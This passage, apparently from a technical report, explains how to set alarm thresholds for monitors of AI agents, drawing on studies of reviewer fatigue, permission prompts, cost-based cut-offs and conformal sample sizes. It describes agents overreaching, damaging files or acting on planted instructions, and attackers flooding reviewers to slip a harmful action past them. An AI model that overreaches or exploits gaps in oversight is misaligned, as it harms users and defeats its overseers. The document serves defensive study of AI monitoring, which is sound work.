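Surveys by security companies, such as Critical Start's *The Impact of Security Alert Overload*, face the same problem, and their figures for the share of false alerts differ widely. Respondents may be estimating from memory. Some may count every alert from every tool, while others count only those left after software has combined and filtered them. A company that sells a remedy for alert overload also has a reason to ask questions that make the problem look large. But respondents disagree even when no vendor is involved. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, one participant said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real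 threat, and another said 50 in 200.

Even if the survey figure were accurate, an operator could not set a threshold from it alone. These surveys report the share of *alarms* that are false, but the operator needs the share of *harmless units* that raise an alarm. To convert one into the other, the operator must know the detection rate and the base rate. For a monitor that catches 80% of harm, "99% of alarms are false" implies a false-alarm rate of 0.8% if 1 task in 10,000 is harmful, and 80% if 1 in 100 is. The survey figure also depends on the thresholds that other organisations had chosen for other tools.

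### Accuracy when most alarms are false

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) tested whether a higher share of false alarms makes reviewers less accurate. They analysed results from 51 volunteers recruited through a university. Each volunteer reviewed 50 simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities and decided which to escalate to a senior analyst. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The table gives medians.

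| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were true | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions that were correct | 74% | 76% |
| Time taken | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Layman and Roden conclude that fewer false alarms would make analysts more accurate, because the share of escalated alarms that were true fell sharply when more of the alarms were false. But most of that fall follows from the higher proportion of false alarms itself. If a reviewer always escalates 80% of true alarms and 25% of false ones, 76% of the escalated alarms would be true in the condition with fewer false alarms and 34% in the condition with more. The overall share of correct decisions hardly changed. The clear effect was that participants with more false alarms took 40% longer.

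This doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy. The *mean* share of true alarms escalated fell from 78% to 69%, and the experiment was too small to show whether the drop was due to chance. The sessions also lasted less than an hour, and one alarm in seven was real even in the harder group. Layman and Roden cite an earlier experiment on phishing emails by Sawyer and Hancock. Detection did get worse in that experiment, but only when 99% of the alarms were false, which is close to the company's mix.

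Working analysts make mistakes even when few alarms compete for their attention. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security operations centre six cases built from real alarms there. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools. They got 60 of the 72 answers right (83%), but gave a valid explanation for only 22 of those 60. For one false alarm, 11 of the 12 answered correctly, but only one could say why the answer was right.

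Two of the six cases were real threats, and 5 of the 24 decisions on them were wrong or blank. Moosmann and colleagues did not vary the number of alarms, so their exercise did not test for fatigue, but it suggests that an operator should not assume reviewers are perfect, even at a quiet centre. A dismissed alarm is weak evidence that a task was harmless, particularly if the reviewer gave no reason.

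Changing the threshold can also make the remaining alarms harder to judge. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested about 200 people on face matches from each of four commercial algorithms. When the threshold allowed more false matches, reviewers of one algorithm's matches wrongly accepted far more of them than reviewers of the others did. An operator who changes the threshold may therefore need to measure reviewers' accuracy again.

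In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated AI agent. It attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to review every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. In another group, a language model approved eight of the permitted actions, and participants reviewed only the remaining ten of the 18. They blocked slightly less overreach, 53.9%, despite seeing fewer prompts.

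If prompts had already been tiring people, the second group should have done better. However, participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions, which is probably too short for fatigue to matter. Some of the overreach was also debatable, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people approved although nobody had asked for it.

People can actively check an agent's work and still miss a problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing agents. They ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they were about as confident on tasks where they found far fewer defects. Fewer alarms would not have solved this.

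### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command. Each request works like an alarm because the agent waits for the user to judge it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on how well people judge these requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and the testers knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

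The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, the program that checks actions in automatic mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and approved only six that they blocked. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

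The fall from 17% to 5% is the most direct evidence that repeated prompts make people less careful. But the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start, so fatigue within a session can account for only a small part of the failure.

The rest may have simpler explanations. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose, and may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. They may also not have understood the commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions and blocked a much larger share, although they also saw far more unwanted actions among the prompts.

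Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment compared people who saw it early with people who saw it late, rather than tracking how each person's care declined. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether it assigned the timing at random. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach 50, some of the fall would be due to differences between testers rather than fatigue.

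Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the results when it announced that the classifier would become the default for most subscribers. An independent repetition would therefore be useful, although small choices in the design could not explain such a wide gap. The commands were "clearly dangerous", so the classifier might do less well on subtler harm. The comparison also covered only detection, and did not measure how many harmless commands the classifier would block.

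Anthropic adds that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many are clicking by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of prompts if 1 in 10,000 were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they do read some requests closely, but they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

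### Whether real attacks get through

The standard example of an ignored alarm comes from the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool found the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the main security centre in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have distrusted the tool, but Kokulu and colleagues say the reason is unknown. The case therefore doesn't show that false alarms led staff to ignore a correct one.

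The records from Illinois contain 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. The centre detected seven through its network-monitoring tool, even though the tool usually raised tens of thousands of other alerts on the same day. It learned of the other four from users or other sources, because the tool had raised no useful alert about them. A higher threshold would have made such misses more common. The records leave out any attack that nobody noticed, and some of those could be among the 3.4 million unexplained alerts.

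Detection could still be slow. When an attacker took over the database server, the first alert came at 3:44 a.m., and an analyst cut the server off at 7:11 a.m. Yang and colleagues found that the centre discovered most attacks during working hours, while more of them began outside those hours. Their data can't separate the effect of fatigue from that of thin night staffing. A browser agent can obey a planted instruction in a single step, so a delay of about three and a half hours would often be as bad as a missed alarm.

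Too many prompts can also lead people to turn review off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, which the study attributes largely to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Reports of damage can't show how often letting an agent act without asking does no harm, but the practice is common. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start with permission checks bypassed.

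Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode, the agent took a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison comes closer to measuring actual harm than the tester experiment. But users chose their own mode, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. A language model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

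If fatigue does lower accuracy, sending reviewers more alarms could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 coding-agent actions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for a fixed number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With that number set at 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw 64% of all actions. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. Turan says these results come from an assumed fatigue curve, not from measurements of people. Assuming that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes is also optimistic, given how Anthropic's testers performed at the start.

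The share of harmful tasks that the company's reviewers recognise is the share the monitor flags multiplied by the share of those flagged tasks that reviewers recognise as harmful. The monitor raises 0.16 true alarms a day. If reviewers recognised 79% of them, the rate for the two real threats in the exercise by Moosmann and colleagues, they would identify a harmful task about every eight days. At 17%, the early rate in Anthropic's experiment, they would identify one about every 37 days, and at 5%, one every 125 days. None of these rates comes from reviewers of a browser agent, so the company would have to measure its own reviewers' rate, for example by planting known harmful cases among the alarms.

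## Choosing a first threshold from review capacity and the cost of errors

On launch day the company has no scores from harmless tasks, but it knows that its reviewers can examine 20 tasks a day, and it can estimate what a review and a missed incident would cost. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes decisions that compete for a fixed number of places from decisions that can be made independently. With 20 reviews a day, the company faces the first kind, because examining one task means passing over another. If it could buy as many reviews as it wanted, it could judge each task separately by comparing the cost of a review with the expected loss from not reviewing the task.

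The company has to decide what an alarm will do before it chooses a threshold, because halting an agent calls for a stricter threshold than sending one tool call to a reviewer. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested monitors that look for agents leaking information. The stricter threshold caught 26% of leaking runs by their first leak, far fewer than the threshold for single calls.

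### Reviewing the highest scores

The simplest rule is to wait until the end of the day, sort the 2,000 tasks by score and review the top 20. This fixes the workload in advance. The rule uses only the order of the scores, so it needs no baseline or labels, and the scores don't have to be probabilities. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (Hassanzadeh, Dervovic and colleagues, 2021), a study of fraud alerts by a bank's research group, reports that no selection rule can do better for a given monitor and number of reviews.

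Sending reviewers the 20 highest-ranked tasks each day does not keep the false-alarm rate at a chosen level. Twenty tasks are 1% of a normal day's 2,000 but 5% of a quiet day's 400, and reviewers get 20 even when the agent has done nothing wrong. The rule also doesn't guarantee that they will see any harmful tasks. If the monitor ranked tasks at random, reviewers would see, on average, 1% of the harmful ones on a normal day.

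A daily list of 20 cases works worst when incidents cluster. If a planted web page hijacks 50 tasks in one day, the reviewers see at most 20 of them, even with a perfect monitor. A fixed threshold would not give them more time, but the number of alarms would jump from about 20 to about 60, a warning that a list of constant length can't provide. Attackers may also adapt to the way a team picks its cases. In the fraud simulations of *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), a selection method trained against an adapting attacker typically beat the alternatives by at least 25%, partly because some of the alternatives planned for only one period at a time.

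Ranking tasks in the evening is also too late to stop a payment made at noon, so the company needs a threshold to act during the day. Hassanzadeh and colleagues prove that the best fixed threshold is the one where the share of all events scoring above it, harmful and harmless together, equals the share the company can review. The company can estimate this threshold without labels. On the second day, it can raise an alarm on any task that scores above the first day's 21st-highest score. That should give about 20 alarms a day on average if the tasks stay similar, but unlike ranking, it doesn't guarantee 20 on any particular day.

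On a public set of card transactions, this kind of threshold detected at most five percentage points less fraud than ranking the whole day's transactions. A threshold that changed with the time of day and the number of inspections left reduced the gap to at most one point. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues had months of earlier transactions to estimate the scores and arrival times from, and they assumed that inspectors never make mistakes.

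If the company runs several detectors, they have to share the 20 places. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that spend money, reports that seven detectors, each allowed 10% false alarms, together sent 47% of cases to review. The company may also prefer to rank tasks by the money at risk times the estimated chance of harm. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) measures a review queue partly by the share of fraudulent dollars caught, which can differ greatly from the share of fraud cases it captures.

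### Pricing the errors

Suppose a review costs $10 and a missed incident costs $20,000. Let p be the probability that a particular task is harmful. If the company reviews the task, it wastes $10 with probability 1 − p. If it doesn't, it loses $20,000 with probability p. Reviewing is cheaper on average when p × 20,000 is greater than (1 − p) × 10, or in general when:

p > C_review / (C_review + C_miss)

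*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this cut-off from a more general rule. Here the cut-off is 10/20,010, or about 1 in 2,000. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a review is therefore worthwhile only if the evidence about a task raises the odds of harm at least about fivefold. This requires a score that is about five times as common among harmful tasks as among harmless ones.

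The formula includes the cost of a review only when the task turns out to be harmless, although a review costs the same either way. Elkan warns against this, citing a well-known credit dataset that assigns a cost to refusing a good borrower but none to refusing a bad one, even though the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. If the $10 is counted for every review, the cut-off becomes C_review/C_miss, which is the version Flores and colleagues use. The two cut-offs barely differ for a $20,000 loss. For a $10 loss, the original formula justifies a review when harm is more likely than not, while the corrected version never does.

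If the inputs are accurate, this cut-off gives the lowest expected cost. It doesn't limit the number of alarms or guarantee any false-alarm or detection rate. It also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 1 in 2,000 of the tasks given a probability of 1 in 2,000 are harmful. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the same formula for security alerts, but only with calibrated probabilities.

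A new operator can't check calibration at this level, because staff would have to label about 20,000 tasks with a probability of 1 in 2,000 to see ten harmful cases. A monitor that gives whole-number scores from 0 to 100 also can't represent the cut-off, which would be 0.05 on that scale. If the company treated the scores as percentages, every task with a score of 1 or more would raise an alarm, including all ten harmless tasks in the first table.

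The company could instead take probabilities calibrated on a benchmark and adjust them to its own base rate. Elkan proves a formula for this. In terms of odds, it multiplies the calibrated odds by the ratio of the company's base-rate odds to the benchmark's. The table applies the formula to a benchmark in which 8% of tasks are harmful.

| Company's base rate | Factor by which evidence must change the odds | Benchmark probability that justifies a review |
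|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 30% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 500 | 98% |

If 1 in 1,000 tasks is harmful, the company should review a task unless the evidence at least halves the odds of harm. If 1 in a million is harmful, it should review only tasks whose scores would indicate near-certain harm on the benchmark. The adjustment also assumes that harmful tasks get the same scores at the company as on the benchmark, and that harmless tasks do too, which the company can't check without a baseline.

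The cut-off can vary by task. Elkan points out that approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. If the browser agent is about to spend $50, a $10 review is worthwhile only when the chance of harm exceeds 20%.

The exact cut-off is very sensitive to the base rate, but the decision to respond to alarms at all is much less so. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, calculate when an operator should ignore a detector's alarms, respond to them, or treat everything as an intrusion. In their example, missing an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. The operator should then respond to alarms if between about 1 in 15 million and 1 in 140 sessions are intrusions, a range that includes the rate of about 1 in 15,000 in the DARPA test data.

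The company's cost ratio is 2,000. If its monitor has an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, responding to alarms is the cheapest policy when between about 1 in 160,000 and 1 in 400 tasks are harmful. That range is broad enough that the company may be able to defend a guess that its share of harmful tasks falls within it. But it has no evidence yet for the detection and false-alarm rates, and the calculation assumes it has enough reviewers to respond to the alarms.

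### When reviewers run out first

Calibrated probabilities must average to the base rate. If the average is 1 in 10,000, no more than a fifth of tasks can have a probability of 1 in 2,000 or higher. That still allows up to 400 tasks a day, twenty times what the reviewers can examine. The actual number depends on the monitor, but review capacity could easily be the tighter limit.

Gao describes both approaches. The operator can maximise detection within a false-alarm limit, or assign values to detections and false alarms and maximise the total. The company can combine them by reviewing the 20 highest-ranked tasks, except any below the cost cut-off. If it trusts its probabilities, it can also work out the value of another review. Suppose the 20th task has a 1 in 500 chance of being harmful. Reviewing it saves $40 on average and costs $10, so hiring more reviewers would probably save money.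 If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the review saves $2 on average and is not worth doing.

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib et al., 2026) simulates what happens when alerts arrive faster than analysts can review them. It models Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, where a bank may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In the simulation, a transfer that nobody has reviewed by then goes through. With three analysts instead of six, 77% of the alerts from a fixed threshold expired before review, compared with 12% under a rule that raised the threshold as the queue grew.

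The adaptive rule was not better overall. With all six analysts, victims lost 12% of their money under the fixed rule and 22% under the adaptive one, partly because the fixed rule also blocked the most suspicious transfers without waiting for an analyst. With three analysts, the losses were about equal. Matching analysts' shifts to the times when payments arrived reduced the share of alerts that expired from 52% to 2% without adding hours. These results depend on assumed review times and accuracy.

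Reviewers' mistakes also affect the cut-off. If reviewers recognise only half of the real cases, a review prevents half as much loss and the cut-off doubles to about 1 in 1,000. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulates the effect of reviewer accuracy for an environmental classifier that was right 92.7% of the time on its own. Sending some cases to reviewers raised accuracy to 93.6% when the reviewers were right 95% of the time, but lowered it to 91.3% when they were right 90% of the time.

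### Rules that need no score

An operator can also require approval for certain kinds of action, whatever the monitor's score. The best candidates are actions that nobody can undo. A user can easily delete a bad draft, but a payment to a thief may be lost for good. In 2025, the Pix recovery mechanism returned only 9% of the money in fraud claims that banks had accepted, according to Zeimarani and colleagues.

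*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple model of how much to review. Let a be the share of actions that the agent takes without review, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action. The expected cost per action is:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The term β represents errors that spread because later actions build on earlier unreviewed ones. If β is zero, the operator should review every action when h is greater than the review cost c, and none when h is less than c. If errors spread, reviewing only some of the actions may be best. With h at 30% of c and β at 1.5, the operator should review about a fifth of them. The book presents this as a conceptual model and does not fit it to data.

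The model is more useful when an operator applies it to one kind of action at a time. An average task in the running example has an expected loss of $2, so reviewing every task at $10 each would waste money. But if 1 in 1,000 payments to new recipients were harmful, at the same $20,000 loss, each would have an expected loss of $20 and the company should review them all. This applies the cost rule using the type of action as evidence instead of a score. The company still has to guess how often each type is harmful, and people may disagree about which types need review. Turan had a language model play three reviewers and label 125 coding-agent actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 safe and the "cautious" one 45.

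An approval rule requires a person to decide before any listed action goes ahead. That person can still decide wrongly, as the experiments with permission prompts showed, and the rule doesn't limit the number of requests. If the agent attempts 300 listed actions a day, the company's reviewers can't handle them, and customers will have to approve their own. The operator must also choose what happens when nobody answers. Refusing the action protects against harm but interrupts legitimate work, while letting it go ahead, as Pix does, makes the protection depend on staffing.

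Narrower permissions avoid these problems by making some actions impossible. A browser agent that can't add a payment recipient can't send money to a new one, however well a planted instruction is written. A limit can reduce the damage without banning the action. For example, Brazil limits Pix transfers from individuals' accounts to R$1,000 between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. unless the customer has raised the limit. But an agent can still do harm with the access it has left, and each restriction makes it less useful.

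Finally, the operator can decline to run an automatic alarm policy until it has enough data, as Gao did in the browser test. Gao doesn't count the resulting lack of false alarms as a success. This choice is easier to defend when permissions and approval rules already cover the most damaging actions.

### Waiting for more than one signal

An operator can wait after an alarm to see whether more arrive, then respond to the pattern. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies waiting-time policies, which set how long to wait after an intrusion signal before acting on it. These policies are motivated by the base-rate problem, which is that most alarms can be false when intrusions are rare.

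Suppose 1 in 10,000 customers is misusing the agent, and the monitor checks each customer twice. Each check flags 80% of misusers and 1% of other customers, and the checks are independent. If the company acts on any alarm, it catches 96% of the misusers, but only about 0.5% of the customers it acts against are guilty. If it waits for two alarms, it catches 64% of the misusers, and about 39% of the customers it acts against are guilty. This improvement depends heavily on the checks being independent. A customer whose legitimate work sets off one alarm will often set off another for the same reason, in which case the second alarm adds almost no evidence.

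The study calculates the optimal waiting time by dynamic programming, a method for planning a series of decisions under uncertainty. The result is hard to apply in many situations, so the study also derives a simpler "myopic" policy. In simulations, this policy performed better than common alternatives such as "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of signals. A follow-up, *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008), considers the waiting time together with the detector's settings.

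These policies still need a threshold to define a signal, and calculating the best wait requires error rates that a new operator lacks. They suit slow misuse, such as a fraud that a user splits into many small requests. They are a poor defence against prompt injection, which can do its damage before a second signal arrives.

### The case for a very low threshold

Even with no data and a large possible loss, a very low threshold may not be the safest choice if reviewers can't handle every alarm. Under the cost formula, a large possible loss justifies reviewing tasks that are 99.9% likely to be harmless. In Turan's calculation, which counted a catastrophic miss as 50 times as costly as a false alarm, the lowest-cost policy was to send almost every action to a person. But the calculation assumed a reviewer who could handle them all, and two-thirds of the actions in the test set needed approval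 or blocking.

With limited reviewers, a lower threshold can reduce detection. Suppose a company's threshold flags 1% of tasks, or 20 a day, and catches 80% of the harmful ones. Reviewers can read every alarm. The company then lowers the threshold to flag 5% of tasks, which catches 95% of the harmful ones but produces 100 alarms a day. If reviewers read the first 20 to arrive and the rest expire, they see only a fifth of the flagged harmful tasks, or 19% of all harmful tasks. They could sort the queue by score instead, but they would have to wait for the day's alarms to come in.

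An attacker could cause the same overload deliberately. In Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer, hiding a malicious action among 50 harmless ones worked 40% of the time when the guard sent 88% of routine actions to review. When the guard sent 26%, the attack needed about 100 harmless actions before it worked at all.

A very low threshold makes sense when the company can respond to every alarm. If the company launches with only 20 tasks a day, its reviewers can read everything. A very low threshold also makes sense if an alarm triggers a small automatic step, such as saving a copy of a file before the agent changes it.

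### The case for starting silent

The best evidence for having an untested monitor raise no alarms at all comes from monitors that intervene automatically. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors that stop a robot when they predict that it will fail. In the main tests, which used robot controllers that already performed well, no monitor clearly reduced cost compared with never intervening. When thresholds were chosen to minimise cost, five of eight configurations raised no alarms on new data. Replacing an immediate stop and reset with a scripted recovery reduced the extra cost by a factor of between 3 and 13.

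Automatic blocking with a poor monitor can be much worse than doing nothing. In simulations by Zeimarani and colleagues, the weakest fraud detector (AUROC 0.70) gave so many payments the same top score that the blocking rule refused about 423,000 legitimate transfers. Fraud and wrongful refusals together cost 7.8 times the money that victims stood to lose, whereas with no intervention victims lost 78% of it.

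Alarms that only send tasks to a reviewer carry much less risk, because the company can cap their number. Twenty reviews a day cost $200. If the monitor works as assumed and review comes in time to prevent the loss, the 0.16 true alarms a day save $3,200 on average, for a net gain of $3,000. If the monitor picks tasks at random, the reviews save only $40, for a net loss of $160. Review is therefore worthwhile if there is at least a 5% chance that the monitor works. If reviewers recognise only 17% of real cases, the required chance rises to about 36%, so the argument for alarms depends more on the reviewers than on the exact threshold.

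Operating without an alarm can also mean missing real attacks. Slowik (2022), in *Revisiting the Idea of the "False Positive"*, gives the example of a rule that detects someone listing the accounts on a network. Routine synchronisation between servers can trigger the rule, but a team that removes it for being noisy will also stop seeing intruders who list accounts. An operator who starts without alarms can avoid some of this loss by recording the scores anyway and having staff check a random sample of tasks.

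## How many harmless examples a threshold needs

Once the company has recorded scores from some harmless tasks, it can replace its provisional threshold with one based on evidence. The number of tasks it needs depends on its alarm budget and how sure it wants to be of staying within that budget, not on how the monitor works.

### The minimum sample

Suppose the company scores m harmless tasks and sets the threshold at the highest score. The tasks must be independent and come from the same population as future tasks. The company wants a false-alarm rate of at most α, say 1%.

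Now consider the top 1% of scores among all the harmless tasks the agent could receive. If at least one of the m tasks scored in that top 1%, the threshold lies within it, and at most 1% of future harmless tasks will score higher. The threshold is too low only if all m tasks missed the top 1%. Each task misses it with probability 1 − α, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep that probability at or below a small number δ, the company needs:

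m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

The table gives the smallest whole number of tasks for three levels of confidence, 1 − δ.

| False-alarm budget | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence, the number of harmless tasks needed is close to 3 divided by the false-alarm budget. Going from 90% to 99% confidence only doubles the number of tasks, while cutting the budget to a tenth multiplies it by ten.

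Tong, Feng and Li (2016) derive this minimum in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. Neyman–Pearson classification caps one kind of error, here false alarms, and then makes the other kind as rare as possible. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) traces the underlying idea to a 1941 paper by Wilks on tolerance regions, which are ranges that contain a stated share of a population with a stated confidence.

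### Using more than the minimum

If the threshold is the highest score among 299 harmless tasks, the false-alarm rate averages 1 in 300. The company's reviewers would get only about seven false alarms a day, although they have time for 20, and the monitor would miss harmful tasks that a lower threshold would catch.

With more examples, the company can use the second-highest score, or the fifth-highest. If the threshold is the r-th highest of m scores, the false-alarm rate exceeds α only when fewer than r of the m tasks scored in the top α. The binomial distribution gives the probability of that:

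Σ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to r − 1

The company picks the largest r for which this sum is at most δ. With r = 1, the sum reduces to (1 − α)ᵐ.

The false-alarm rate of such a threshold follows a Beta distribution with parameters r and m − r + 1, whose mean is r/(m + 1). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why this holds whatever the shape of the score distribution. Only the ranks of the scores matter, so the scores can be treated as uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the monitor raises an alarm only for scores above the threshold, ties can lower the false-alarm rate but not increase it.

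For a 1% budget at 95% confidence, the company would get these thresholds:

| Harmless tasks | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | Highest score | 0.33% | 7 |
| 473 | Second-highest | 0.42% | 8 |
| 913 | Fifth-highest | 0.55% | 11 |
| 1,568 | Tenth-highest | 0.64% | 13 |

Extra examples help less if the monitor uses only a few distinct scores. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score emails for signs of phishing and spam, and it returned only ten different values. With 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration, false-alarm budgets of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% all led to the same threshold, which caught 56% of the bad emails. When they let the model's answers vary and averaged three per email, the monitor caught 73% at the 1% budget.

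### An average guarantee and a confident one

Many operators would settle for fewer than 299 tasks, perhaps without realising it. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn any score into decisions with a controlled error rate, and its standard guarantee holds *on average* over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. An average false-alarm rate of 1% requires only 99 harmless tasks, because a threshold set at the highest of their scores has an average rate of 1 in 100. But with a single draw of 99 tasks, there is a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that the actual rate is above 1%.

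Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, consider a company that has paid for one calibration set. The average guarantee means that the method works across many companies with different data, but it gives this company little assurance about its own threshold, which may come from an "unlucky" sample. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows that a conformal threshold can also have a confidence guarantee if it meets a binomial condition like the one above.

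The plain quantile recipe does no better. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets, each with about 500 examples of the class whose error rate they wanted to limit. For each data set, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the error rate in the sample at or below 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true error rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which tests a rule on held-back data, did not help.

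*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) supports the common rule of thumb that 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes. That number works well for a 10% false-alarm budget, since the actual rate will usually be between about 8% and 12%. For a 1% budget, the rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%, so the company could get from 10 to 34 false alarms a day.

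Bista and colleagues measured this spread for a small phishing classifier with a 1% false-alarm budget. The average rate was 0.6% whether they used 100 legitimate emails or 1,000. But with 100 emails the standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points, so some thresholds gave rates well above 1%. With 1,000 it was 0.2 points.

The average guarantee suits an operator who often recomputes the threshold from fresh data, because the errors partly cancel out over time, while the confident guarantee suits one who sets a threshold once and keeps it. Under either guarantee, the number of false alarms still varies from day to day. With a true rate of exactly 1% and independent tasks, the company would get 12 to 29 false alarms on most days. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) offers a version of the confident guarantee that covers the rate an operator actually sees over a future period of fixed length.

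### Why independence is the hard condition

The formula multiplies together the probability of a miss on each task, which is correct only if the tasks are independent. Suppose the company's 1,000 harmless runs come from 23 task templates, such as "find this customer's latest invoice" with different names filled in. If all runs of a template get the same score, the company has had only 23 chances to see a score in the top 1%. The probability that it saw none is 79%, whereas the formula gives 0.004% if all 1,000 runs are treated as independent.

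Real runs of a template differ somewhat, so 1,000 of them are worth more than 23 units. The usual estimate divides the number of runs by a "design effect", which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to test prompts built from a few templates:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Here k is the average number of runs per template and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same template. A set of 1,000 runs from 23 templates is equivalent to about 190 independent runs if ρ is 0.1, and about 45 if ρ is 0.5.

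More runs of the same templates add little information. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) simulated an agent that attempts 20 tasks 20 times each. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the success rate, but the correct figure was 7.3. Raising the number of attempts to 100 per task shrank the incorrect figure further but didn't remove the uncertainty from having only 20 tasks. Scoring the same run repeatedly doesn't help much either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same language model gave only as much information as one to two independent ratings.

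The correlation that matters for setting a threshold is how strongly runs in the same group tend to fall on the same side of it. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that this correlation changes with the threshold and can differ greatly from the correlation between the scores themselves. In a collection of news documents, about 1,000 sentences drawn as whole documents gave as much information as 217 independent sentences for estimating the median score, and as much as 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

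An operator can't put such an adjusted number into the sample-size formula, because it describes how much a threshold varies in large samples and provides no guarantee. Noonan also gives a guarantee that allows any dependence within groups, but it needs about 15,000 groups of equal size for a 1% budget at 95% confidence. Keeping one randomly chosen run from each template and discarding the rest brings the requirement back to 299 templates. The result then applies to a run from a new template, with rare and popular templates counting equally.

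The company's 2,000 first-day tasks may have the same weakness. If they come from 150 customers who each repeat similar errands, it is safest to count them as 150 units. That is enough for a 5% budget but only half of what a 1% budget needs.

### Gao's four tests

Gao applied these rules in four settings, requiring 95% confidence each time. Most of the monitors read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Some were combined with a second monitor that read only the visible text.

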